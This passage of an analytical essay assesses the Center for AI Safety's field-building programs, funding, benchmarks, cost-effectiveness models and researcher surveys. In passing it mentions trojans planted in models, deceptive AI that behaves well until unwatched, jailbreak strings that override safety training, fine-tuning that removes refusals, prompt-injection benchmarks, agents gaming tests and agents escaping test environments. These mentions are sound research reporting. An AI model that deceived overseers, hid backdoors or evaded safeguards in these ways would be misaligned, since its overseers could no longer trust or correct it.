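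A third criticism is that the right-hand side of the bow tie, which covers recovery, is empty if the event in the middle is an existential catastrophe, since nobody recovers from one. A safety engineer at an oil company can put a good deal of effort into fire crews and evacuation. The course's students have to work entirely on prevention, on the left, or choose an earlier event for the middle from which recovery is still possible, such as an AI agent escaping from a test environment.

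### Prizes for thinking about catastrophe

The center held its first research workshop in late 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, where it also hosted a social for people interested in safety. The organizers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to emphasize existential risk and discuss it openly. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained well how their work related to existential risk. Entrants for the second half had to engage with existing arguments about that risk or with strategies for reducing it.

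The prizes are the clearest case of the center carrying out the agenda, because they paid researchers to do what Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked for in the X-Risk Sheet a few months before. They also share the sheet's weakness, since a graduate student with a finished paper on image recognition could spend a weekend writing a page on extinction for a share of $50,000. Some entrants would become interested in the subject, but others would only learn which phrases the judges liked.

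The Center for AI Safety returned to NeurIPS in December 2024 with a workshop on AI agents, which received 51 submissions and accepted 34. That year it also held socials at ICML and ICLR, two other top conferences. Its review of the year, *AISN #45* (2024), estimates that more than 200 researchers came to them. Thousands of people attend these conferences, so the socials reached only a small part of the field, probably those who were already curious.

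The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition, also held at NeurIPS in 2022. A trojan is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a neural network. For example, a classifier might identify road signs correctly until one carries a certain yellow sticker. Entrants had to tell networks with trojans from clean ones and work out what the trojans did. In another part of the contest, they built trojans that would be hard to find. Mazeika and Hendrycks were among the organizers. A second edition in 2023 moved on to language models.

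The contest was, in the essays' term, a microcosm of a more distant problem, that of an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave. The oil engineer doubted that the two had much in common, since a person creates a trojan by tampering with the data, whereas a deceptive AI would acquire its goals in training without anyone intending it. Woodside answered that tampering with data is one way to put such behavior into a model. Trojans are convenient for practice because the organizers know which networks contain one. But a detector might learn to spot signs of tampering and miss a deceptive model that nobody had tampered with.

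In 2022, the center also gave three awards for robustness papers at ECCV, a computer-vision conference. The awards were for defenses against attacks that nobody had specified in advance or that a person could see, while most researchers in the area studied changes to an image that were too small to see.

### Computing power, with conditions

Hendrycks and Woodside had listed a safety team's computing power among their fourteen factors. The center could not give more computing power to safety teams inside AI companies, but it could help university researchers, and its computing cluster is probably its largest contribution to the field's resources.

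By the end of 2024, about 350 researchers had used the cluster and produced 109 papers, 77 of them that year. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 4,000 citations to these papers, an average of about 37 each, though a few famous papers probably account for many of the citations. In one of the best known, researchers found an automatic way to write strings of text that made GPT-4 and other chatbots ignore their safety training. Another group showed that a few hundred dollars of extra training could remove most of the refusals from Llama 2, a model Meta had released for anyone to download.

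The conditions for using the cluster connect it to the essays. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page refers applicants to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and the safety course for suitable topics. The center's *New Project Approval Form* applies the agenda's second pillar by excluding work that improves general capabilities, including work that makes models safer only because it makes them more capable.

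The rule is hard to apply. One supported paper showed that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that need "B is A." Knowing about this failure is useful, but fixing it would mainly make a company's model more capable.

Access has since narrowed. By September 2025, the center was taking new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The cluster then had 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page listed 80. The A100 dates from 2020 and the center may have retired old machines, but 80 of them is a small resource for studying the models that companies now train. As of that month, the center's website had impact reports for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025, so there is no comparable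 count of papers after 2024.

### Benchmarks

Schmidt Sciences also paid for SafeBench, which offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for new safety benchmarks. The competition follows the essays' emphasis on benchmarks. By the end of 2024, 120 researchers had registered. The top prizes in 2025 went to AgentDojo, Cybench and BackdoorLLM. AgentDojo tests whether text hidden in an email or web page can hijack an AI agent, Cybench tests hacking skills, and BackdoorLLM is a set of attacks that plant trojans in language models.

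All three measure AI models. The competition's categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications, so an entry that measured a lab's incident reporting or how often its executives overrule testers could not easily have won. The center seems to have accepted the essays' division of labor, in which technical problems come first and culture follows.

There is some evidence that such benchmarks reach the people who decide on releases. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety made HarmBench, a standard way to compare methods of getting a model to do harmful things. The center reports that the US and UK AI safety institutes used it when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Hendrycks and Mazeika had predicted that decision-makers would use whatever methods researchers already had, and this looks like an example.

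Humanity's Last Exam fits the agenda less well. The center and the company Scale AI built this benchmark by collecting extremely hard questions from experts, with more than 1,200 collaborators by the end of 2024. The center argues that nobody can oversee AI properly without knowing how capable it is. But the exam measures general ability, and companies soon began quoting their scores in product announcements. Also in 2024, the center published *Safetywashing*, which argues that many supposed safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. The exam was never presented as a measure of safety, but it gave developers another target, the sort of side effect that the essays told safety researchers to avoid.

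### Two government grant programs

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation invited proposals for a $20 million program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid part of the cost. Later that year the foundation awarded $10.9 million to a first group of 11 projects.

Neither Hendrycks nor Woodside ran the program, but Hendrycks was evidently close to it. He announced it on LessWrong, writing that it came after a year of negotiation, and thanked Open Philanthropy for its support. The call for proposals also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. The center applies almost the same rule to its cluster, and few people outside this circle were using it at the time. Hendrycks therefore probably influenced the program, but these facts don't show how much, or whether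 the foundation would have funded similar research without him.

If he did help bring it about, it may matter more than anything the center ran itself. A National Science Foundation grant pays for doctoral students and counts towards a professor's promotion, the kinds of incentive proposed in the essays. The projects themselves were technical.

The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants resemble PAIS's work on diffuse factors mostly in name. The government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, announced the program in May 2024 with up to £8.5 million, and planned about 20 grants of up to £200,000 in the first round. The program was for research on protecting the systems where people were using AI, such as schools, hospitals, financial markets and the news media, while PAIS is more concerned with the conditions under which people build AI. Shahar Avin, who studies catastrophic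 risk at Cambridge, and Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, led the program, and neither contributed to the PAIS essays. Both efforts are based on the view that examining the model alone isn't enough, but many people held that view before 2022.

### Philosophers and a textbook

The 2023 Philosophy Fellowship moved further from the essays' empirical focus. The center brought in philosophers for seven months because it thought the field's concepts were still vague and that philosophers are trained to clarify them. The *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* are drafts on questions such as whether an AI that follows moral rules would be safe. One of the fellows, Simon Goldstein, wrote a survey of deceptive behavior by AI systems with Hendrycks and others.

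The link to diffuse factors is therefore weak, although the fellowship probably made the subject more respectable in philosophy departments. In 2026 the center has a three-month AI and Society Fellowship, whose fellows study the effects of advanced AI on society and the institutions and policies that might help. This work is closer to the sociotechnical pillar, but it focuses more on society at large than on the developers.

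The sociotechnical pillar gets its fullest treatment in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), which has chapters on safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems. The safety engineering chapter covers the nines of reliability, safe design principles and STAMP. Much of the material in these chapters will be familiar to readers of the essays. For example, the reading list for the complex systems chapter includes *The Systems Bible*, which the third essay also used.

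Intro to ML Safety assumes a background in machine learning, but the textbook is for people without one, such as civil servants, lawyers and managers. An online course based on the textbook had 240 participants in 2024, and by late 2026 the center was describing it as training for more than 1,000 people. The center has since added a free introductory course on Coursera. If culture in AI companies depends on who has the authority to stop a release, as *Challenger* and SUBSAFE suggest, then teaching future regulators and executives may improve it more than adding a lecture on trojans would. But nobody has published evidence that graduates of the course use what they learned in such decisions.

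### From researchers to the public

The center had tried some outreach from the start. In August 2022 it offered *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, a call for articles and videos explaining large-scale AI risks to ordinary people. The big change came in May 2023 with the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the third pioneer the essays had mentioned, did not.

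The statement was short enough for people who agreed on little else to sign, and more than 700 researchers and public figures eventually did. It was also too short to commit them to anything, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a rushed launch. Even so, it fits the essays' advice to shift public opinion carefully. Its effect on researchers' attitudes is a question for later.

In 2024 the center's sister organization, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored the California bill SB 1047 with State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. More than 120 employees of leading AI companies supported it, but several of the companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it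 singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

The case for a higher grade here is weak. Laws, audits and whistleblowers all appear in the lists that Hendrycks and his coauthors drew up in 2022, and the bill would have forced companies to address them, but the lists are so broad that this proves little. The essays proposed winning over researchers with problems, benchmarks and money, which is a different strategy from campaigning for legislation. Legislation does address one reader's question from 2022 about who would enforce the incentives on companies.

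Woodside had left the center by then and later co-founded the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It is milder than SB 1047, but it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks. In Leveson's terms, it repairs some of the channels that carry information upwards. Of everything the two writers have contributed to since 2022, this law probably does the most to change conditions inside AI companies, though it came from outside the research field they had set out to change.

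The center's campaigns have since become much louder. In October 2026 it supported Team Human, in which online creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers called for an international agreement to slow AI development. Around the same time, the Center for AI Safety announced the winners of a contest for songs about life with AI, with a $15,000 first prize, and co-hosted a retreat in Los Angeles for actors and media executives. The essays were far more cautious about alarming campaigns. Hendrycks may have been right to be cautious then and right to change later, as the systems became more powerful and many leading researchers became alarmed themselves.

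### What stopped, and what is left of the idea

In December 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page listed the 2022 workshop, the trojan competition, the robustness awards and the Philosophy Fellowship as past projects, without giving reasons. Some were one-off events. Others may have ended under the rule about stopping less successful projects, but the center has continued the same kind of work in new forms, which suggests that it did not regard them as failures. The center's lists are also a poor guide to which projects are active. In November 2026, its *Work overview* still advertised the SafeBench prizes in the present tense, more than a year after the winners had been chosen.

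The Center for AI Safety's stated principles have barely changed. On its *Research Projects* page, the center still rejects research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. On its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, Hendrycks says that preventing extreme risks takes "more than just technical work." The center's technical research in 2026 includes CheatBench, which measures how often AI agents game the tests they are given, and a study of whether AI systems behave as though they have wellbeing.

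The Center for AI Safety still works on diffuse factors, but on different ones, such as competition and law, which were both among the original fourteen. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks wrote in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, is about how rival states might deter one another from a reckless race. In November 2026, the center's *AISN #85* argued that restrictions on data centers would not be enough, partly because companies can build elsewhere, and that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on the development process.

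Safety culture, which Hendrycks and Mazeika ranked first, now gets little attention. The textbook still covers it, but none of the projects in the center's overview surveys the staff of an AI company, trains its managers or tests whether the five habits help. The closest thing to such a program in 2026 was a White House accord, published that September, in which six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams, bring in outside assessors and have both report to an independent committee of the board. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes these commitments as voluntary and as going little further than what the leading companies had already promised. The idea resembles Hendrycks and Woodside's, but there is no sign that it came from them.

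## How much were the programs worth by their sponsor's own estimate?

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety commissioned models to help it choose between programs. According to these models, its social event at the NeurIPS conference did about 170 times as much for safety research per dollar as paying a very able scientist for a year. By the same estimate, ML Safety Scholars did about a ninth as much per dollar as paying the scientist. Most of the models' inputs are guesses, and the models cover only technical research, which leaves out much of what PAIS was meant to add.

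*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers the social, the workshop and the Trojan Detection Challenge, and a companion evaluation covers programs for students. Hendrycks and Zhang gave the modelers high-level guidance.

### What the models count

The models count quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity. The scientist must also be working on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models harder to fool. Other work counts for more or less than this. For each participant, the modelers add up the value of a career over the 60 years after the program starts:

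QARYs = ∫₀⁶⁰ *L* × *S* × *A* × *R* × *P* × *D* × *K* d*t*

- *L* is labor, the share of a full working year that the person spends on research.
- *S* is scientist-equivalence, the value of an hour's work by this type of researcher compared with a research scientist's.
- *A* is ability, where 1 is the average in machine learning.
- *R* is the relevance of the topic, where 1 is adversarial robustness.
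- *P* is productivity compared with the person's peak.
- *D* is the time discount, which makes later research count for less.
- *K* is the chance that the person still works in AI.

The modelers do this calculation once with the program and once without it. The difference is the program's benefit, which they divide by its cost in millions of dollars.

Their simplest example is a program that spends $100,000 on 100 average scientists whose research has nothing to do with safety. Afterwards each has a 1 percent chance of working on adversarial robustness, so the average relevance of their work rises from 0 to 0.01. If every other factor equals 1 for 60 years, the benefit is

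100 × 60 × 0.01 = 60 QARYs

or 600 per $1 million. Very little has to happen for the program to achieve this. On average, one scientist changes topic for life and the other 99 carry on as before.

### The estimates

The table includes two programs from outside the center. The student group is a well-funded university club like those at Harvard and MIT, and the Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day program for high school students. The last column compares each program's value per dollar with that of funding one scientist.

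| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | Compared with one scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | 170 times |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | 19 times |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | 2.3 times |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | 2 times |
| *One scientist for a year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | 1 |
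| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | 0.8 times |
| *One doctoral student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | 0.2 times |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | 0.1 times |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | 0.03 times |

The last column also shows how much the modelers could have overestimated each program's benefit before funding the scientist became the better choice. The social's true benefit could be 170 times smaller than they estimated, the workshop's 19 times smaller, and the Trojan Detection Challenge's only 2.3 times smaller.

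The social's rate is a bit misleading because $1 million would pay for about 190 socials, and there aren't nearly enough large machine-learning conferences to host them. The workshop's total benefit was more than twice the social's. The modelers acknowledge that socials scale badly, and they don't conclude that the center should give up workshops and prizes.

The ML Safety Scholars course looks like a bad bargain compared with funding a scientist only if the funder can find one ten times as able as the average. A reader asked how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years. The modelers had assumed a scientist of that ability who switches from irrelevant work to trojans, which the center considered ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. These assumptions give 100 QARYs, which the discount and a small adjustment for productivity reduce to 84. An average scientist would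 produce 8.4, or 17 per $1 million, slightly less than the course.

The low score for one of the center's own courses suggests that the modelers weren't simply flattering their sponsor. The center had already replaced that course with Intro to ML Safety for other reasons, so the estimate was consistent with its earlier decision.

A reader asked whether the center had changed its programs because of the results, but its later choices are hard to interpret. It held more socials in 2024, as the results would suggest, but it also offered $250,000 in SafeBench prizes. The modelers had estimated that cutting $75,000 from the workshop's prizes would roughly double its value per dollar. They also thought a prize on a sufficiently relevant topic could do very well, so SafeBench doesn't necessarily contradict their findings.

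### Where the inputs came from

The modelers surveyed people with experience of such programs and combined their answers with the views of the center's staff. They write that most of the assumptions came from "a short moment of thought", followed by adjustments for consistency.

| Input | Assumed value | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | About 300 at the social | Rough counts and practitioners' answers |
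| Change in research topics | 2 percent of contestants' other work moves to trojans | Practitioners' beliefs, then adjusted |
| Relevance of topics | Trojans 10, making AI averse to power 100 | The center's judgment |
| Type of researcher | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer or doctoral student 0.1 | Judgment |
| Discount on later research | 20 percent a year | The center's judgment |

The most important of these are the changes in topic. The modelers assumed that before the Trojan Detection Challenge, half of the contestants' research was on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half was on topics with a relevance of 0.1. This gives an average of 5.05. If 2 percent of the other half then moves to trojans, the average becomes

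0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 0.1 ≈ 5.15

which is an increase of about 2 percent. They assumed no lasting change for engineers.

An evaluator could hardly detect so small a change. To tell reliably whether the share of researchers working on trojans had risen from 50 to 51 percent, by the usual statistical standards, the evaluator would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

people in each of two groups. The modelers put the cost per contestant at roughly $300, so the challenge's budget covered only a little over 200 people. An effect could be large enough to justify the program and still be far too small to measure.

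The assumed increase in relevance for the social is about 0.05, equivalent to one attendee in 200 switching from irrelevant research to trojans and staying there. Among 300 people, that is one or two converts. The event was so cheap that it would still match the scientist with only about a 1 percent chance of producing one such convert, so the estimate of 29,000 is less absurd than it looks. But the modelers counted anyone who stayed longer than five minutes as an attendee, and nobody knows whether there were any converts.

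The weight on professors more than doubles the estimates for the social and the workshop. It cuts the estimate for the Trojan Detection Challenge by about 60 percent, because many contestants were engineers. Professors influence their students, so each should probably count as more than one scientist. But they may be harder to convert, since a professor with grants and doctoral students in one subject can't easily move to another.

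The 20 percent annual discount limits how much even a very long career can count. If this year's research is worth 1, next year's is worth 0.8 and the following year's 0.64, so even an endless career would total only 5. Research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as research now, which lowers the estimates for undergraduate programs, since most of their students would not become researchers for years. Together with smaller adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, the discount cut the estimate for the ML Safety Scholars course about 50-fold, compared with 14-fold for the three professional programs. The estimate for the undergraduate stipends fell by almost the same factor as the course's, but the stipends still scored 340, compared with 19 for the course. The modelers attributed the course's low score mostly to the relatively small change they expected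 it to make to the relevance of students' later research.

The modelers justified the discount by arguing that someone who joins a new research field of three people can influence its direction much more than someone who joins a field of 300. They also thought a 30 percent discount was plausible. But others expect the best safety research to need more advanced AI models and better concepts, in which case later work could be worth more. The choice of discount doesn't affect the ranking of the three professional programs, but it can decide whether a funder should prefer students or professionals.

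An estimate for AI Safety Camp, another training program, shows how much these choices matter, because it changed without any new information about the camp's graduates. The evaluator first calculated 333 QARYs per $1 million, assuming that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would work for ten years. Applying the 20 percent discount and counting only half the participants as scientists reduced this to about 75. A three-year delay before people started work would halve that figure.

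### What readers objected to

A reader on LessWrong thought the results depended heavily on how many people the social and workshop converted, and asked where those numbers came from. The modelers said they had asked practitioners what participants worked on before and after, then applied the center's views on how relevant each topic was. They agreed that surveying participants would be better, but argued that conversions mattered little to the ranking because their assumed effects on relevance differed only about twofold between programs, while cost per participant differed about twentyfold.

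The reader replied that this was fine for turning one's own intuitions into decisions but not obviously useful to anyone else. The reader added that the ranking would change if workshops actually produced 100 times as many conversions as socials. This seems right, since the twofold difference was itself a guess. The modelers also say that switching between two plausible views about the relevance of research topics could change a program's estimated impact more than a thousandfold, which is more than the social's margin over the scientist.

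Another reader of the code was surprised by its estimates that a single social could make attendees' research 25 percent more relevant and that each attendee was worth about half a QARY. The increase in relevance looks smaller in absolute terms, from 0.21 to 0.26, because attendees started from a low base. The same reader noticed that one part of the code assumed 400 attendees while another produced an average of about 312. This may be a mistake, but it would change the result by less than a third, far less than the uncertainty about conversions.

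The models are still somewhat useful. The modelers published their code, so someone who disagrees with an assumption about professors or discounting can change it and see how the estimate changes. Without a model, the center would have had to make similar guesses without writing them down, and readers could not have found the ones they disagreed with.

### The missing diffuse effects

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* acknowledges that its models are reductionist and may ignore interactions between programs, threshold effects and diffuse effects. Hendrycks and Woodside accused other people of ignoring these same kinds of effects when asking for a direct impact on risk.

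The programs might interact if, for example, a workshop gave a student an idea that needed the center's computing cluster. Neither program alone would produce anything in that case, so adding up separate estimates would miss the benefit of having both. There might also be a threshold if conference reviewers took safety papers seriously only after seeing a few dozen good ones. The first workshops would then seem useless, and a later one would get the credit.

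The models also give no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. If someone took the center's course and then wrote a law requiring AI companies to report accidents, the estimated benefit would be zero. Teaching an executive to delay a dangerous release would also count as zero. By this measure, SB 53 and the Statement on AI Risk had value only if they led people to do more safety research.

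The center could account for some diffuse effects by assigning higher relevance to topics that improve the field's habits, but those values would only reflect its belief that the topics have that effect. The evaluation's relevance values also cannot fall below 0, so no research counts as harmful, even though PAIS devoted a pillar to the problem of safety research that makes AI more dangerous.

The modelers chose QARYs because researchers and their topics are much easier to observe than changes in existential risk. The choice is reasonable, but it means the models test how well the center recruits technical researchers and can't show whether work on diffuse factors is worthwhile.

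### Following up applicants who just missed

Later programs have mostly relied on asking participants what they gained, which is risky because people can value a program that didn't work. The people behind an advice service for farmers describe an example in an article on NextBillion, a website about business and development. Farmers' survey answers suggested that the service was valuable, but a randomized trial found that it had failed in its main aim of teaching them better farming practices.

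In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters examined 17 programs that train people for careers in AI safety. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She estimates that such programs have received at least $70 million. One program had raised $35 million and claimed that 25 percent of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term.

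MATS, a research fellowship with about 120 fellows in each cohort, was one of the more open programs. In an older survey, 78 percent of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. But 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part unpaid, and Thomas-Walters thinks people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, with the caveat that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

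Looking up graduates' careers avoids the problem of who answers a survey, but it still doesn't show what the program changed. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay analyzed more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and provisionally found that around 80 percent of alumni were still working in AI safety. Over 10 percent had gone on to another fellowship. Clay left open how many would have entered the field without a fellowship.

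Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly got into a program with those who narrowly missed. Selectors can't rate applicants precisely, so people close to the cutoff should be similar. An evaluator could then check public records to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. This design, called regression discontinuity, wouldn't require programs to change how they select participants. Programs would need a lawful basis for reusing application data, and should publish their definitions of success before looking at the results.

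The center could try this with ML Safety Scholars if it kept its ratings of the more than 450 applicants. It could compare the 50 lowest-rated applicants it admitted with the 50 highest-rated applicants it rejected. The admitted group would have to include those who dropped out.

Such a small study could detect only a very large effect. If 20 percent of the rejected students had joined the field, about 45 percent of the admitted ones would have had to join for the study to detect the difference reliably. Combining ten courses of this size would lower that to about 28 percent. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling data across programs.

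Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs short training courses, replied that the three best participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. An evaluator who compared the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would learn nothing about those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. A funder can use her design to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but she concedes that it isn't necessarily the best way to decide whether the program should exist.

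Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, objected to a commenter's stronger proposal to choose fellows partly by lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and want to pick the people they work with, and Kidd thought the field was too short of time to risk a weaker cohort. He also said that MATS aims to get people into the field sooner, even if they would have got there eventually. Researchers could use a comparison group to measure this too, by recording how long each person took to find a first job.

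A comparison group doesn't show whether someone else would have filled a graduate's job equally well. If someone else would have, the program helped the graduate without adding anything to the field. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else they seriously considered and what they would have done without the person they hired.

Funders may know more than they publish. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, had investigated MATS in detail but never shared the results. Thomas-Walters's audit prompted ML4Good to publish its own assessment, which included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good planned to include one for its next cohort.

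### Evidence when there is no comparison group

Nobody can compare a research field that had a safety workshop with an identical one that didn't. Public policy evaluators face similar problems and sometimes use contribution analysis. They write down how a program is supposed to lead to its result, look for evidence at each step, and consider what else could explain what they find. They then judge whether the program made a real contribution, without claiming it was the only cause.

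To evaluate the NeurIPS workshop, the center could start with the people who competed for its prizes for explaining existential risk. It could read the papers they wrote in the two years before and after the workshop, then ask them what influenced their choice of topic, without mentioning the workshop. If their topics didn't change, the workshop would have failed at an early step toward improving the field this way. A change might have another cause, because OpenAI released ChatGPT during the conference and many researchers became more interested in AI's risks.

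Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey that asked 329 people to list the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty percent named a program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came up most often, at 25 percent. This kind of open question is better than asking people whether a particular program helped them. But the survey covered people who already worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it missed those who joined a university group and then lost interest.

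Process tracing examines a single case in more detail. An investigator asks what evidence should exist if one event led to another, and how likely that evidence would be if it hadn't. One of the career histories Bergal collected shows how this might work. A student called Max had worried about advanced AI since high school but didn't know anyone was working on it. At a retreat he met someone who offered him a teaching job at a bootcamp, which led to an internship and then a job offer around the time he graduated. Emails could confirm each step. The retreat probably didn't cause Max's concern about AI, but it seems to have helped him find a way to act on it.

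The same method could help settle how much Hendrycks influenced the National Science Foundation's grant program. If the foundation had written its rule against funding general improvements in capability before he contacted it, he could not have been the source. A dated draft in which officials added the rule after meeting him would be strong evidence that he was. Suppose an investigator began by thinking his influence as likely as not, and judged that such a draft had a 40 percent chance of existing if he was the source and a 2 percent chance if he wasn't. Finding it would raise the probability to

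0.4 / (0.4 + 0.02) ≈ 0.95

These figures are only illustrative, and the investigator would still need to ask whether the rule made the funded research any better.

Leading indicators are signs that should change well before the final outcome. Thomas-Walters suggests measuring how long jobs in AI safety stay vacant and how many people apply for each. If good applicants already far outnumber the jobs, another training course for beginners may add little, and the money might do more good paying for experienced mentors.

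Kidd warned that such short-term measures could be highly misleading, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as progress. Some think training models on people's preferences has made AI safer, while others think it has increased the danger. An organization can also improve an indicator without improving anything else, as BP's falling injury rate showed. For instance, the center could raise the number of safety papers just by holding more workshops. It would learn more by checking whether researchers who had never attended a workshop were using the methods in those papers.

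## Has AI research come to take safety more seriously, and is the agenda a cause?

AI researchers take safety more seriously than they did ten years ago, but much of the measured change in their opinions came before the Pragmatic AI Safety essays. The agenda is therefore hard to credit with changing the field as a whole, though some of its specific contributions are easy to trace.

Hendrycks and Woodside's writing offers two ways to judge whether AI research has come to take safety more seriously. In 2022 they complained that many machine-learning researchers rolled their eyes at safety. The year before, Hendrycks had given a target in the Alignment Newsletter, where he hoped that more than a third of the machine-learning research community would work on safety problems, which he thought needed thousands of researchers. He also wanted the field to treat AI at least as seriously as the safety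 of nuclear power plants. The complaint is about researchers' attitudes and the target is about what they work on, so the field could do well on one and badly on the other.

### What researchers say

The longest record of attitudes comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare it with the earlier ones. AI Impacts asked respondents how much society should prioritize AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. Baobao Zhang and others included a similar question in a 2019 survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

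| Year | Response rate | People answering | Want safety prioritized more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 167 | 49% |
| 2019 (different definition) | 20% | up to 524 | 68% |
| 2022 | 17% | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 15% | 1,329 | 70% |

AI Impacts defined safety research as work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI systems, excluding any safety that comes from making them more capable. This is close to the agenda's rule about capabilities externalities. But its examples included interpretability, formal verification and policy research as well as existential risk, so a respondent who answered "more" might only want better tools for understanding neural networks.

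Support rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, far too much to be chance. AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey in the summer, within about three months of the essays, and the 2019 figure suggests that most of the rise had happened years earlier. That figure may be too high, because Zhang and the others used a looser definition, which included making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Even so, a few essays on internet forums can't have caused a 19-point rise so quickly.

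The change from 2022 to 2023 is only 2 points, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 263 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 1,329) ≈ 0.06

or 6 points either way. This is surprising, because between the two surveys OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, thousands of people signed open letters about AI risk, and governments started to discuss regulation. None of it visibly moved the answer. However, the question asks about more safety research than at present, and the present had changed too. A researcher who wanted twice as much in 2022 might have got it by 2023 and then wanted twice as much again.

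Wanting society to do more safety research is also different from wanting to do it oneself. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and respondents overall rated it more important than those in 2016 had. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and that judgment matters more for the one-third target than the importance rating does.

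The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 of those replies were counted. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023.

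The median can double when only a few respondents change their minds, because people answer such questions in round numbers. The share who gave a chance of at least 10 percent rose from about 47 percent across the three wordings used in 2023 to 51 percent in the new round. That moved the median from 5 to 10 percent, while the average estimate rose only from about 16.5 to 18.2 percent. The response rate also fell from 15 to 10 percent. If worried researchers had become a little more willing to fill in the survey, the figures could have shifted this much without anyone changing their mind.

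Newer evidence is much thinner. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in early October 2026. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which is probably about the same poll, reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping. In 2023, 35 percent of AI Impacts' respondents thought slower progress would be best and 38 percent wanted it faster. Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, but a poll of 103 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the questions were different.

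Some experts seem even more alarmed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 under business as usual. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and the panel was not a sample of AI researchers in general.

### Has the eye-rolling stopped?

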